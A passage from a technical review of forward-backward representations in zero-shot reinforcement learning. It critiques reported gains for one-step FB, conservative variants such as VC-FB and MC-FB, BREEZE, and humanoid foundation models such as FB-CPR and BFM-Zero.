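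Zheng and colleagues count six domains on which one-step FB has the best score or comes within 5% of it, but the rounded averages in the table support only five. They also report that one-step FB improves on FB by a factor of 1.4 on average, without giving a formula. They probably took the plain average of the ten ratios, which is 1.43. The quadruped (2.6) and Jaco (2.2) contribute most of the gain, and the other eight ratios average 1.18. One of those eight, the 1.5 for moving a cube, reflects a rise in the success rate from 2% to 3%.

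In the abstract, Zheng and colleagues instead give an improvement of 24%, which they repeat in the ICML 2026 version. They don't explain this figure. The geometric mean of the ten ratios would give 34%, and dividing the sum of one-step FB's scores by the sum of FB's would give 50%.

The agents in these tests differ from those in the theorems because Zheng and colleagues multiply each reward r by a weight proportional to exp(τr) before averaging rB, a practice they took from the humanoid work of Tirinzoni and colleagues. At τ = 10, one of the settings they used, a state with a reward of 1 counts about 300 times as much as a state with a reward of 0.5, instead of twice as much. This weighting makes the task vector a nonlinear function of the reward, so the vector for a sum of rewards is no longer the sum of their vectors. Focusing on the best states the agent has seen may help in practice,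 but the agent's scores then provide little evidence of how well the linear formula works.

On all six OGBench domains, tuning also turned off the penalty that keeps FB's B orthonormal. Without this penalty, raw distances and angles between task vectors have no fixed meaning, so the spaces that scored best there don't have a readable geometry. When Zheng and colleagues varied the number of dimensions, d, between 25 and 512 for one-step FB, performance changed considerably but did not rise steadily with d.

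The selected policies also served as starting points for further training with rewards, on one quadruped task and one manipulation task. Starting from one-step FB was on average 40% more sample-efficient than starting from the other pretrained policies, so it took about 29% less experience to reach the same result. All of them eventually performed about as well as TD3.

### When the data are narrow or poor

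Most of these scores come from data that an exploration algorithm collected to cover the environment widely. Records from a factory or a heating system usually cover much less, because their controllers were doing one job. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2023) studies what happens to a forward-backward model trained on such narrow data.

The problem comes from the action a′ in the loss, because the policy picks whichever action has the highest predicted score, even if it never appears in the data. If the model overrates an action that nobody tried, the policy picks it, the inflated prediction becomes a training target for the preceding state, and no recorded transition corrects it. Jeen and colleagues found that, in a maze, predicted values rose as the dataset became smaller and less varied, while the agent's actual returns were low.

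The failure became visible when every leftward action was deleted from a maze dataset. The standard model overrated the missing actions and reached neither of two test goals, even though the remaining data contained enough information to reach both.

The remedy adapts conservative Q-learning (CQL), a single-task algorithm that lowers the values of actions missing from the data. The value-conservative version, VC-FB, adds a penalty that lowers F(s, a, z)ᵀz for high-scoring actions and raises it for recorded ones, using task vectors drawn from the whole space. With this change, the agent reached both goals in the maze.

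A second version, MC-FB, lowers the predicted visits FᵀB instead, so the model treats an untried action as unlikely to reach any given state. Jeen and colleagues justify this by assuming that rewards are never negative. If some rewards are negative, this can make an untried action look better. For example, if the action would lead to 2 discounted steps in a state with a reward of −1, and the model lowers its prediction to 0.5, the action's estimated value rises from −2 to −0.5.

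Both versions were tested on 17 tasks in four domains, using 100,000 transitions from each of three exploration datasets. The standard model had an aggregate score of 99, MC-FB 136 and VC-FB 148. VC-FB scored 20% higher than CQL, although CQL was trained on the rewards for each task. On the full datasets the differences were small, with scores of 256 for the standard model, 271 for MC-FB and 267 for VC-FB, because a large dataset contains most of the actions the policy might choose.

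Data from a single task caused far greater problems. On recordings of a simulated walker and cheetah at different levels of skill, the standard model reached only 10% of CQL's score. The conservative versions did 5.6 and 6.8 times better, but still worse than CQL. When Zheng and colleagues later trained FB and one-step FB on highly suboptimal ant-maze data, both methods performed worse. Modelling the data-collecting policy avoids the circular dependence, but it can't make up for a lack of good behaviour in the data.

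Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, looked directly at the visit predictions of trained models. Visits can't be negative, yet many of the predictions were, and others were enormous. MC-FB's penalty reduced these errors without eliminating them. Their own method, BREEZE, makes three changes:

- It estimates the value of the next state from recorded actions only, using the weighted loss from implicit Q-learning.
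- Its policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into actions. It learns by imitating recorded actions, with more weight on those that F scores highly. At use, it proposes several actions and takes the one with the highest score.
- F and B use attention layers, which can combine information about state, action and task more flexibly. Simply enlarging the original networks had not helped.

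On 100,000-transition samples, BREEZE had the highest average score in 11 of 12 combinations of robot and dataset. On walker data from the algorithm that seeks unfamiliar states, it scored 525, compared with 350 for VC-FB and 264 for FB. On the full datasets, it led in 9 of 12 combinations, and Hilbert representations led in the other three.

Much of this gain comes from the policy. On the quadruped, replacing the diffusion model with a simpler policy lowered the score from 725 to 530, while restoring the original networks for F and B lowered it only to 685. BREEZE's results are therefore good evidence that a better way of choosing actions helps, but weaker evidence that the task space has improved. Generating actions by diffusion also takes more computation.

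The same experiments cast some doubt on the conservative versions. Jeen and colleagues had found no loss from VC-FB on the full datasets, but here it scored below the standard model on them in 10 of 12 combinations. Most differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

FB's scores differ far more between papers. On the quadruped, with data from the same exploration algorithm, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues report 671 for FB, while Zheng and colleagues report 246. One-step FB's winning score of 645 is below the higher figure. Part of the explanation may be that the BREEZE paper reports the best point in training, whereas the 2026 paper averages late ones. Picking the best point requires testing the policies on the tasks, which an agent facing a new reward can't do in advance. A fall from 671 to 246 in the same model would be evidence of unstable training, but the two teams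 used different code and settings, so their figures can't show whether that happened.

### Humanoid robots

The most impressive demonstrations involve humanoids. Random exploration is nearly useless for them because a robot with so many joints mostly falls over when it moves at random. FB-CPR, the 2025 model by Tirinzoni and colleagues, collects its own experience in simulation, guided by motion-capture data. They report that it is competitive with methods trained for each task at following recorded movements, reaching poses and optimising rewards.

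The discriminator gives a bonus for states like those in the motion recordings, so the policy learns to stand and walk instead of thrashing on the floor. The data distribution ρ from which F and B learn therefore contains more human-like movement, so B uses more of its dimensions to represent differences between such movements.

The bonus also changes what the policy optimises. Suppose one action has a predicted return of 10 and looks unnatural, while another has a return of 8 and earns a bonus of 3 for looking human. The agent takes the second, although under the theorem it should take the first. This is sensible for most uses of a humanoid, but if a reward requires a movement unlike anything people do, the bonus discourages that movement.

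In 2025, BFM-Zero applied this approach to a real robot. Task vectors derived from rewards, goal poses and recorded motions steered the policy without retraining, which shows that the link between task vector and behaviour can carry over from simulation to hardware. The training objective also included safety penalties and a score for human-like motion, so this is a success for the combined system.

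In 2026, CrossBFM extended one robot's task space to three others. Its tracking errors measure how well the robots imitate given movements, but not whether a new reward selects the right movement, because the task vectors came from motions rather than rewards.

Success on humanoids doesn't test the claim that one representation can optimise all rewards, because people chose reward tasks that make sense for a human body, such as walking or raising the arms, and the motion data favour the same kind of behaviour. A direct test would draw rewards at random from a stated distribution and compare the policy selected for each reward with the best one. Zheng and colleagues could do this with three states, but nobody knows the best policy on a humanoid. Researchers can still look for a better policy than the selected one. Sikchi and colleagues searched a humanoid model's task space and found that,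 even on hand-picked tasks, the formula had missed much better policies that the model already contained.
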